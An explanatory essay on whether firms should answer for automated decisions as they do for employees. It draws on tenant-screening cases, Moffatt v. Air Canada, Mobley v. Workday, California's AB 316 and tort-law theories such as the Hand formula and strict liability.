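# Automated Decisions Without Recourse: Should Firms Answer for Software as They Answer for People?

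## How an automated decision can leave a person with no recourse

An automated decision is one about a person or business that software makes or mainly shapes. Lenders, insurers, employers, landlords and public agencies rely on such decisions. A decision is solely automated if no person played a real part in it before it took effect. Software gets some cases wrong, as people do. A further problem arises when the person affected has nobody to take the error up with. She then has no recourse, meaning no practical way to get an explanation, a correction, a reversal or compensation.

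Rented housing shows the problem well because there are few steps between application and refusal, and software is already common in the process. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California. Almost two-thirds of the landlords had received screening reports with a machine-generated score or recommendation, and a fifth had received predictions, such as the risk that an applicant would pay late or damage the property.

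### One refusal, step by step

A hypothetical tenant who has paid her rent on time for nine years applies for an apartment from a mid-sized management company. She fills in an online form, pays a fee and agrees to a background check. Four days later, she learns from a no-reply email that she did not meet the criteria of the company's "third-party screening service". She does not know that she scored 412, that the company accepts nobody under 450, or that her file contains an eviction case against another woman with the same name.

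The two firms that matter most here are the developer, which builds or sells the decision system, and the deployer, which uses it on people.

| Step | In the tenant's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Credit file, income check, court records (one of them another woman's) | Credit bureaus, courts and data brokers supply the records; the developer matches them to her |
| Score | A formula turns the file into 412 | The developer |
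| Threshold | Any score under 450 fails | The management company, as deployer |
| Action | The application system closes her file and moves to the next | The management company, which chose to let the score settle the matter |
| Message | A template email with no return address | The management company |

Errors enter automated decisions at the first step, when data is collected. Tenant screening tools assemble credit and criminal history, income checks, and records of rent payments and evictions, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The federal consumer finance regulator received roughly 26,700 complaints about screening between January 2019 and September 2022, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information, including wrong eviction records. Complaints are a poor guide to how often reports are wrong, since only people who find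 an error can complain about it.

At the second step, landlords used to draw their own conclusions from the raw reports that screening firms delivered. TechEquity found that landlords now often rely more heavily on the score than on the records that come with it. Scoring does not require a purpose-built formula. For *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), a researcher gave language models a few facts about an applicant (three years in the job, $60,000 a year, a credit score of 680, no missed rent in five years) and told them to rate the application from 0 to 100 and return only the number. A landlord could copy this experiment in an afternoon.

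It is easy to lose sight of who controls the threshold. In 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers part of the rent. She scored 324 and needed 443. The management company told her that a third-party service had denied her tenancy, but the report from that service, SafeRent Solutions, indicated that the management company had set the threshold, according to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). Louis sued SafeRent, whose lawyers argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision, as Bedayn (2024) reports in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*. The landlord and the software firm each held the other responsible, and each was partly right.

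### Five things that make a decision answerable

The political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and sanctions may follow. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In practice, a person who has been refused needs five things: an identifiable decider, a standard of conduct, reasons, someone able to change the outcome, and a remedy. A tenant turned down in person by a letting agent may already have several of these. She can see who the agent is, ask him why, show him her rent receipts and, if he will not look at them, ask for his manager.

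The email gives her one company's name and a vague reference to another. Most renters know no more than that. When TechEquity asked renters who had screened them, 3% named a screening firm and 76% named their landlord or property manager. The 76% were mistaken about who did the screening, as the survey counts them, though the landlord did choose the tool. According to Shelterforce (2025), Louis learned only months later, from a legal aid lawyer, that the refusal had not been a personal decision. *Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 study of how to evaluate AI systems, describes the same pattern in a 2018 lawsuit over CrimSAFE, a product that allegedly rejected applicants over past arrests, even where prosecutors had withdrawn the charges. Responsibility was divided among landlords, software providers and data brokers, and the study calls the result "accountability shadows".

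The law sets a standard of conduct for parts of the tenant's case. The Fair Housing Act bars discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and disability, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires screening firms to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. She has a fair argument under the second act about the stranger's eviction record. She has a much weaker case against the cut-off of 450, because neither act, as GAO summarises them, requires a non-discriminatory threshold to be sensible. Federal housing guidance once went further and advised landlords to base decisions on their own judgement, not a screening company's. The Trump administration has since rolled back the federal protections on screening, according to Planetizen's *Tenant Screening* (2025).

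Accuracy statistics can also make it seem that nobody is at fault. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy in testing and performs just as well in use. Its makers can call every misdiagnosis an expected error. A screening firm could say the same of the tenant's 412, though few people would accept that answer from a letting agent who had mixed up two women's files.

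Firms often give only a broad category as the reason for a refusal. ProPublica's *How Your Shadow Credit Score Could Decide Whether You Get an Apartment* describes a Habitat America applicant named Fuller, who was first refused without a reason. She raised her credit score from 632 to 663, applied to another of the company's complexes, and was refused again six days later, this time with a form on which the box for "credit history" was highlighted. The form gave no details of what in that history had counted against her or how far short she had fallen. A tick beside "rental history" would mislead the invented tenant, because her rental history is spotless.

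It can also be unclear who can change the outcome. Louis sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied, "We do not accept appeals", and added that it could not override the screening result. A landlord that sets its own threshold can presumably make an exception to it, but may really have no control over other parts of the process. According to a press release from NCLC (2022), a consumer law group, the plaintiffs alleged that a landlord could neither adjust a SafeRent score nor see how the formula weighted the data. The case settled, so no trial tested that allegation.

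An applicant may be unable to get an error fixed even when an employee is helpful. Dillon Forst, who had spent eight years as a licensed mortgage banker, describes in CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026) how he got an approval email and signed a lease, but then the check on his income stalled. An employee acknowledged a calculation error, yet he still could not find out who could fix it. This is one applicant's account, and he could not inspect the software, so the staff may have been at fault. When software runs the whole process, the obstacle is more basic. The software can take in only the kinds of information its designers provided for, as the philosopher Trystan Goetze points out in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*. If the form has no field for "that eviction was not mine", the tenant cannot enter that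 information.

If she gets past all this and finds the false record, she must dispute it with the screening firm, which has 30 days to respond. The Markup found that by then the landlord may have let the apartment to someone else, so even a successful dispute may not get her the apartment. Louis ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more in a less desirable area. A judge approved the settlement of her lawsuit in November 2024, three and a half years after the refusal.

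### Recourse, review and liability

Computer scientists use "recourse" in a narrower sense. They define "algorithmic recourse" as advice on what a rejected applicant must change to be accepted, such as paying down a debt. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models a decision-maker who can choose which applicants get this advice. In the model, the decision-maker does best by rejecting low scorers outright, accepting high scorers, and offering the advice only to those in between. The decision-maker also gains by setting the requirement higher than some applicants would like, so the offer can leave them worse off. Anyone who offers this kind of advice assumes the refusal was correct. The tenant has nothing to change and so needs recourse in the broad sense.

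A decision process is contestable if the affected party can challenge an outcome and have it changed. A helpline that explains the tenant's score but cannot change it provides some recourse but no contestability. A company can provide human involvement without human review, or the reverse. Human involvement means that a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect, such as a clerk who reads the file before the email goes out. Human review happens afterwards, when a person with the power to change the decision reconsiders it.

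Cooper and colleagues distinguish the accountable party, who answers for a harm, from the liable party, who compensates the victim. Under strict liability, the liable party must pay even without proof of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and the SafeRent settlement shows why the difference matters. The firm paid more than $2.2 million and, for five years, gave up scoring applicants who use vouchers, but it admitted no fault. The settlement compensated Louis and the other tenants, but nobody answered for the refusals.

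### When nobody refuses anything

The tenant who is refused at least knows the outcome. Suppose instead that the management company ranks forty applicants by score and telephones the top five. If she ranks nineteenth, she hears nothing. She has not missed a fixed threshold, because her place depends on the other thirty-nine applicants, and any correction that moves her up moves someone else down. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) describes the same difficulty in platform work, where a worker may receive fewer tasks without learning what score the system assigned or how declining one job affected it. Uber's deactivations, which close a driver's account, are closer to the tenant's refusal, while Google's demotions, which lower a website's place in search results, are closer to her hearing nothing.

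### Where the argument comes from

People have worried about this since at least 1979, when a slide in an IBM presentation said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "Accountability in a Computerized Society" identified four barriers to accountability. First, many people build and run a system, so it is hard to tell who is to blame. Second, programmers treat "bugs" as a natural hazard. Third, people blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Fourth, software firms claim strong ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what those products do. The tenant's rejection closely fits this pattern, including the blame placed on a "third-party screening service" in the email.

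In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron examined automated decisions by government. American agencies owe people due process, which in its basic form means notice of a decision and a chance to object to it. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of errors after its launch in September 2004. Many occurred because programmers had mistranslated rules into code. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. The system kept no adequate record of its steps, so a family could not tell whether it had gotten their facts or the law wrong.

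Citron also saw why hearings might not help. American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Hiring an expert to decipher a system's code is expensive, and the expense looks absurd when only one family's food stamps are at stake, although the same fault may be hitting thousands of other families. Due process does not bind a private landlord, but Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argued that its safeguards should extend to scoring systems, giving people a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a mistaken score.

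### The claim and two doubts about it

This work led to the human standard of accountability, which holds that whoever uses software to make a decision owes the affected person at least what they would owe if an employee had made it. The management company could not excuse a letting agent's mistake by saying that the agent takes no replies, so under this standard it cannot excuse the software's mistake that way either. But the standard gives tenants very little where the law lets landlords turn people away without explanation.

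One objection is that software may decide better than people and be easier to hold to account. A manager may not know why he disliked an applicant, and can lie about it if he does. An investigator with access to an algorithm can change one feature of an application and see whether the result changes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) bases its case for algorithms on this, but only where the process is "well-regulated". Nobody offered the tenant such access. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, goes further, arguing that punishment is only a clumsy way to make people behave better, and that engineers can improve software's behaviour more directly.

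Organisations can also leave people with no recourse without using computers. The essay *Accountability Sinks* describes 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in April 1999 without import papers. Nobody could correct the error or send the animals back, and staff put them all through an industrial shredder.

The usual remedy, having a person check the machine, is also open to doubt. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Citron already suspected hearing officers of it. If the management company hired a reviewer who looked at the 412, assumed it was justified and confirmed the refusal, the tenant would still be without an apartment despite the human review.

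## Why a firm should answer for what its software decides

If a letting agent turns a tenant away because of her race, she can sue the company that employs him without proving that the company itself did anything wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and it makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another commits while acting on its behalf. The company must pay if the agent broke the law in the course of his job, even if it chose him carefully, trained him well and told him in writing never to discriminate.

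The rule applies only when someone has done wrong. Software has no legal duties and can't be sued, so a firm that replaces the agent with a scoring system may also remove the wrong it would have been liable for. The tenant would then have to show that the firm itself was at fault, for instance because it ignored complaints about the score. That is harder to prove, even though she has lost the same apartment.

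### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada relied on something like this gap in a dispute over 880 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot,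 but Moffatt still got no refund.

Moffatt brought the claim without a lawyer to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". The well-known "separate legal entity" phrase is therefore his reading of the defence. The airline's actual argument was odder, because taken literally it would also have freed the airline from liability for its human staff.

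Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. Nor did it help the airline that the correct rule was one click away. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, $812.02 in all. (He made two addition errors of $10 each on the way, both in the airline's favour. By his own method the damages come to $670.88.)

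The ruling carries limited legal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools. Even that may overstate how new the ruling was, since the airline never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and it could have been a pre-programmed script.

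Rivers also based the airline's liability on negligent misrepresentation rather than vicarious liability, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its own statements accurate. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have escaped liability. Moffatt had telephoned an Air Canada employee on November 11 to ask how large the discount would be. If that employee had carelessly given the chatbot's wrong answer, the airline would have been liable under the ordinary rule for employees, however well it had trained them. So the case falls a little short of treating people and software equally. It also concerned a chatbot's advice rather than a decision made by software, since people at the airline decided to withhold the refund.

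### Control, benefit and incentives

One reason a firm should answer in full for its software, as it would for an employee, is that it controls how the software is used. The management company chose the service that screened the tenant, set the cut-off and can abandon both tomorrow, while the tenant can do nothing about either. A firm may reply that it controls the system in general but not the output in a particular case. Employers are in the same position with their staff. A delivery company pays for a collision its driver causes, even though it cannot steer the van from head office.

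A better objection is that a firm often has less control over bought software than over its own employees. A manager can ask a letting agent why he refused an applicant, retrain him or sit in on his next viewing. With licensed software, the firm can do little more than change the threshold or cancel the subscription. Control is therefore a good reason to hold somebody responsible, but a weaker reason to hold only the firm using the software responsible.

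The argument from benefit is that a firm that keeps the savings from automation should in fairness bear the losses too, because the people it decides about never agreed to the risk. This works well enough for an ordinary business, but less well when others share the gains. The software's developer earns a fee, and if cheap screening lowers rents, other tenants also gain, yet nobody thinks those tenants should contribute to the damages. A public agency makes no profit from its benefits system, but a family whose food stamps it wrongly stops has as good a claim as anyone.

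The strongest argument is about incentives, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. A firm can have an employee make a decision, which costs it 10, or have software make it, which costs 2. The expected harm from mistakes (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 4 per decision for the employee and 15 for the software.

| Who decides | Cost of deciding | Expected harm | Firm's cost under equal liability | Firm's cost if software is exempt |
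|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 10 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Software | 2 | 15 | 17 | 2 |

Under equal liability, the firm keeps the employee, because the employee costs it 14 and software would cost it 17. If the law exempts software, software costs the firm only 2, so the firm automates even though software does more harm. The firm saves 12, the people it decides about bear 15 with no compensation, and the total cost to everyone rises from 14 to 17.

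Under equal liability, a firm might still choose software that makes more mistakes than people do. The software costs 2 to run, 8 less than the employee, so the firm would still automate if the software's expected harm were 11, nearly three times the employee's. The total would be 13, still less than the total for the employee. Anyone who thinks a person should never face a higher risk of error just because it saves money needs a separate argument about how strict the standard should be.

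Liability also affects how good the software is. Suppose the developer could cut the harm from 15 to 5 by spending another 3 per decision on checking records. The total cost, including harm, would be 10, lower than for either option in the table. A firm that pays for the harm would buy the improved version. An exempt firm would have no financial reason to, because its own costs would rise from 2 to 5.

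The argument's weak point is its assumption that victims are compensated in full. If they recover only a share *p* of the harm, whether an employee or software caused it, the employee costs the firm 10 + 4*p* and the software costs it 2 + 15*p*. The two are equal when 11*p* = 8, so if victims recover less than about 73% of the harm, the firm automates even though the law treats both methods identically. People who cannot find out what happened to them are unlikely to recover close to that much. Liability also does not deter harm that the law does not recognise, such as a refusal based on a senseless cut-off.

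### The responsibility gap

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly answer for what some machines do. On the ordinary view, which he took as his starting point, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what was happening and had control over it. The operator or manufacturer of a traditional machine meets that condition. But when a machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered since it left the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility cannot bridge.

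Much of the software that refuses people falls outside this argument. A fixed formula that gave the tenant a score of 412 would give the same score tomorrow, and a person set the cutoff at 450. Where the argument does apply, its conclusion is only that nobody is to blame, and strict liability does not require blame. Owners of dangerous animals, for example, pay for bites that nobody could have predicted. A refused applicant can get the record corrected and collect compensation even if nobody deserves punishment.

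Another reply is that the firm is to blame for deciding to deploy the software. A lender that cannot predict what its system will do presumably knows this and uses the system anyway. This argument is persuasive for a lender that skipped the testing, but less so for one that tested thoroughly, monitored the results and still, in a rare case, refused somebody for no reason anyone can reconstruct. Some gap in blame therefore probably remains. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a version of it as the "retribution gap", in which people who suffer harm want a culprit but there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

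In "Algorithms Acting Badly" (2021), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis pointed out that the law generally recognises a corporation's conduct only through the people who work for it. As software takes over their work, less of what the corporation does counts as its conduct. He proposed that the law treat an algorithm's actions as the corporation's own if the corporation controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. This test applies the two reasons for liability given above, and it doesn't require anyone to find an employee who did wrong or pretend that software is a person.

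The test is hard to apply to bought software, because the developer and the deployer may each control part of it and each benefit. Some wrongs also require a state of mind, such as an intention to discriminate. Diamantis had addressed that problem in "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020), arguing that a corporation's algorithms can form part of its mind for legal purposes. Courts have not adopted that view, and claims of intentional discrimination still depend on what people intended.

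### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has legislated against the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, created *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but the wording reaches much further. Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system and is sued over harm from it may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

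Tort law compensates people for injuries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, courts look for a human action behind the injury, and a defendant may escape liability if an independent cause produced it. A defendant whose AI system misdiagnosed a patient might call the system an independent cause. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some developers had already tried this defence, and calls the ban on it "narrow but targeted".

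The section is narrow. It gives nobody a new right to sue, and it preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants may also point to the fault of other people or firms. Suppose the tenant lived in California and had a valid claim over the other woman's eviction record. The screening firm could not argue that its scoring model had acted on its own. It could still argue that the tenant would have scored below 450 even with a clean file, that nobody could have foreseen the mix-up, or that the management company should never have relied on the score alone.

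The ban stops a firm from arguing that its system acted by itself, but the firm may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. This foreseeability defence could bring back much of what the ban takes away, and Matthias's argument rests on the same kind of unpredictability. Judges will have to decide where one defence ends and the other begins. A firm that knew its system was unpredictable should have little success with the second, because it could foresee errors of some kind, if not the specific one that occurred.

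### Mobley v. Workday

AB 316 leaves the developer and the deployer free to blame each other, as SafeRent and the management company did in Mary Louis's case. The most important American lawsuit over which of them is responsible concerns hiring. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. By his account, he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and got none. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company rejected his application at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after receiving it.

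Mobley sued Workday rather than those companies. The federal laws against discrimination in hiring bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that it was neither, only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed his second attempt in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). In July 2024 Lin let most of the case go ahead, giving her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

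The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a third party becomes such an agent, and is itself liable, if an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. Unlike vicarious liability, which makes the employer answer for its agent, this agency theory makes the agent liable alongside the employer.

Workday objected that an appeals court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin answered that the court had relied on employers' control over their supervisors, reasoning that an employer that has paid for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Nobody had alleged that Workday's customers had similar control over Workday's software.

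She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who do not know this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was going on. If the vendor were exempt too, it seemed that nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination.

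Lin came as close as a court is likely to come to holding firms accountable for software as they are for people. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes "between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". In a 1982 case, a court had held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. If Workday were right, Lin wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

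But she said that if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of the email service that delivers the rejections. A good deal of software falls between these tools and Workday's software as Mobley describes it. It ranks or highlights applicants but leaves the rejecting to a recruiter, and the order does not settle which makers of such software would be agents.

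Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged nothing to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and knowing about a discriminatory effect is not enough. She let the claims of disparate impact proceed. A plaintiff can bring these without proving intent, against a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin has not found that Workday's software rejected Mobley or that it discriminates against anyone.

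The later rulings have mostly gone against Workday:

- In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into, for applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this as a "low bar".
- In March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. She dismissed some of the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint.
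- In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its headquarters in California. According to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, she also let through a claim that the software treats signs such as gaps in employment as stand-ins for disability.

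Workday denies wrongdoing and told Sellers's publication that its technology looks only at job qualifications. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

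AB 316 would not stop that argument, because Workday is blaming its customers, not its software. The argument also has some force under the human standard. If a recruitment firm had sent people to help at hundreds of employers, and some of those people only took notes while others rejected candidates, a court would want to know who had done what.

To belong to the age collective, an applicant must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, and Workday contends that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. That may be true, but an applicant who receives a rejection email cannot know whether a feature was on. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reason not to treat a quick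 rejection as proof of AI, but it does not show that the features made no difference, because it compares kinds of outcome and not rates. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap, since the data they obtained contains no ages and their expert did not analyse age or offer an opinion on causation.

Sellers cites court filings for the often-repeated figure of roughly 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's tools. That total may include applications that a recruiter read and rejected on Workday's platform, and the November filings contain no figure for rejections by the AI features themselves.

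### Buyers who cannot inspect what they buy

Employers remain liable even if Workday loses. Sellers quotes a lawyer who told employers that they answer for their vendors' mistakes, even when a vendor advertises its product as free of bias. This is reasonable for a large employer, which can hire statisticians, demand data and switch vendors. But a dental practice with nine employees or a landlord with six apartments cannot see the training data, and the vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret. They also make too few decisions to spot a pattern, so a practice that fills two jobs a year could use a badly biased tool for a decade without noticing.

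Liability is supposed to make a firm more careful, but this landlord has few ways to take more care. He can keep using the software and pay for harm he could not have detected, or give up software that might have been better than his own judgement. Outside experts may miss problems too. Sellers mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an overall bias audit and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

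The usual reply is that the landlord should deal with the problem by contract. After the 2025 ruling, the law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* to audit their vendors and ask for documentation. A buyer can also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the developer will cover the buyer's losses from claims over the product. In the numerical example, a developer that gave one would have to charge at least 17 for the bad software (2 to run it and 15 for the harm), and nobody would pay that when an employee costs 14. If it spent the extra 3 on checking records, it could charge as little as 10. The indemnity therefore gives the developer, which can fix the fault, a reason to do so, even though the victim sued only the landlord. If a developer refused to give an indemnity at any price, the buyer would also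 have some reason to doubt the software.

This works between firms of similar size with lawyers on both sides. A small landlord usually gets the vendor's standard terms, which may well cap the vendor's liability at a few months' fees. A promise from a start-up that has since gone bankrupt is worth nothing. Some courts will not enforce such promises for discrimination claims. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the owner of apartment buildings pass its liability for breaches of disability and housing law on to the architect, because an owner who could do so would have less reason to comply. In 2017 another appeals court allowed a city to enforce an indemnity in a disability case, so whether a court will enforce the promise depends partly on where the lawsuit is filed.

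The small deployer should still answer to the refused applicant, because she knows even less about the software than he does and did not choose it. But his limited knowledge and bargaining power are a good reason to make the developer answer to her directly as well, as Lin's agency theory does for hiring, and to divide liability according to what each firm did, as Colorado's law now attempts to do. The developer then pays for its share of the harm even when the landlord had no power to negotiate.

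## Should software meet the same standard as a person, or a stricter one?

Once a court knows which firm must answer for a refusal, it must still decide which mistakes the firm must pay for. The two basic rules are negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its position, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, as *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Vicarious liability combines the two, since the letting agent's employer pays only if the agent did something wrong, but pays even if the employer did not.

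### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a January 1944 accident in New York harbour. The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke away from its pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board.

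In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Hand held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard its vessel during daylight working hours, so it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in practice *P* has to mean the reduction in probability that the precaution would achieve.

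Suppose an audit of a tenant-screening process costs $40,000 and cuts the share of applications wrongly refused by one percentage point, and that each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $500. The audit then prevents an average loss of $5 per application (0.01 × $500).

| Who decides | Applications | Loss the audit prevents | Cost of the audit | Is the audit owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 50 | $250 | $40,000 | No |
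| Software | 100,000 | $500,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

The same rule applies in both rows, but it requires the firm to audit only the software, because the dividing line is 8,000 applications. A company with 2,000 managers who handle 50 files each also decides 100,000 cases, but if each manager has his own habits, it would need 2,000 audits, costing $80 million. One audit of the software covers every file. (A checklist shared by all the managers would be more like software, because one correction would reach them all.) Under the same rule, a landlord with six apartments does not have to audit the software he rents, but the developer that uses it to score applicants for all its customers probably must audit it.

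*L*, the size of the loss, is the hardest term to estimate. Flour and barges have market prices, but it is much harder to value what a family loses by spending two more months in a relative's spare room. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, with exceptions such as the careless statement in Moffatt's case against Air Canada. The formula is therefore more useful to a legislature deciding how much testing to require than to a refused tenant considering a lawsuit.

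### The case for strict liability

If the firm pays for its audit and the software still wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, at a loss of $500 each, the expected loss is $10 per application. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken due care owes none of it. Shavell shows that negligence therefore leads firms to take the right amount of care but to do too much of the harmful activity. If screening one more applicant is worth $6 to a landlord, he will do it, although it costs applicants $10 on average. Under strict liability he would stop, because he would owe the $10. This matters more for software than for people because software isn't limited by a manager's working hours. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to work out what an audit would have cost and achieved.

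Courts usually impose strict liability only if an activity is both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the second condition. Automated screening illustrates why. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Under the courts' approach, the case for strict liability weakens as a practice spreads, even though the total harm grows.

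An economic model supports the opposite conclusion. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, consider software that makes a prediction for a user, who can then put effort into judging what is at stake in the particular case. A landlord might buy a prediction that an applicant will pay late, then consider how much a late payment would matter to him. If he overrates the software and is strictly liable for the harm, the developer can sell him a worse product. If the developer is strictly liable for everything, the landlord has no reason to make that effort. In the model, a negligence rule that sets a minimum quality for the software generally does best. This assumes that a court can measure quality, which is a large assumption when the developer holds the data.

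### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose five landlords each wrongly refuse one good tenant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same good tenant is one in 100,000. If they all use the same software and the same records, it is one in ten. The number of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases, but in the second they all fall on the same people. If one landlord refuses a tenant, she can try another, but if every landlord refuses her, she loses much more than five times $500. Correlation therefore raises *L* in Hand's formula, and with it the care that software requires.

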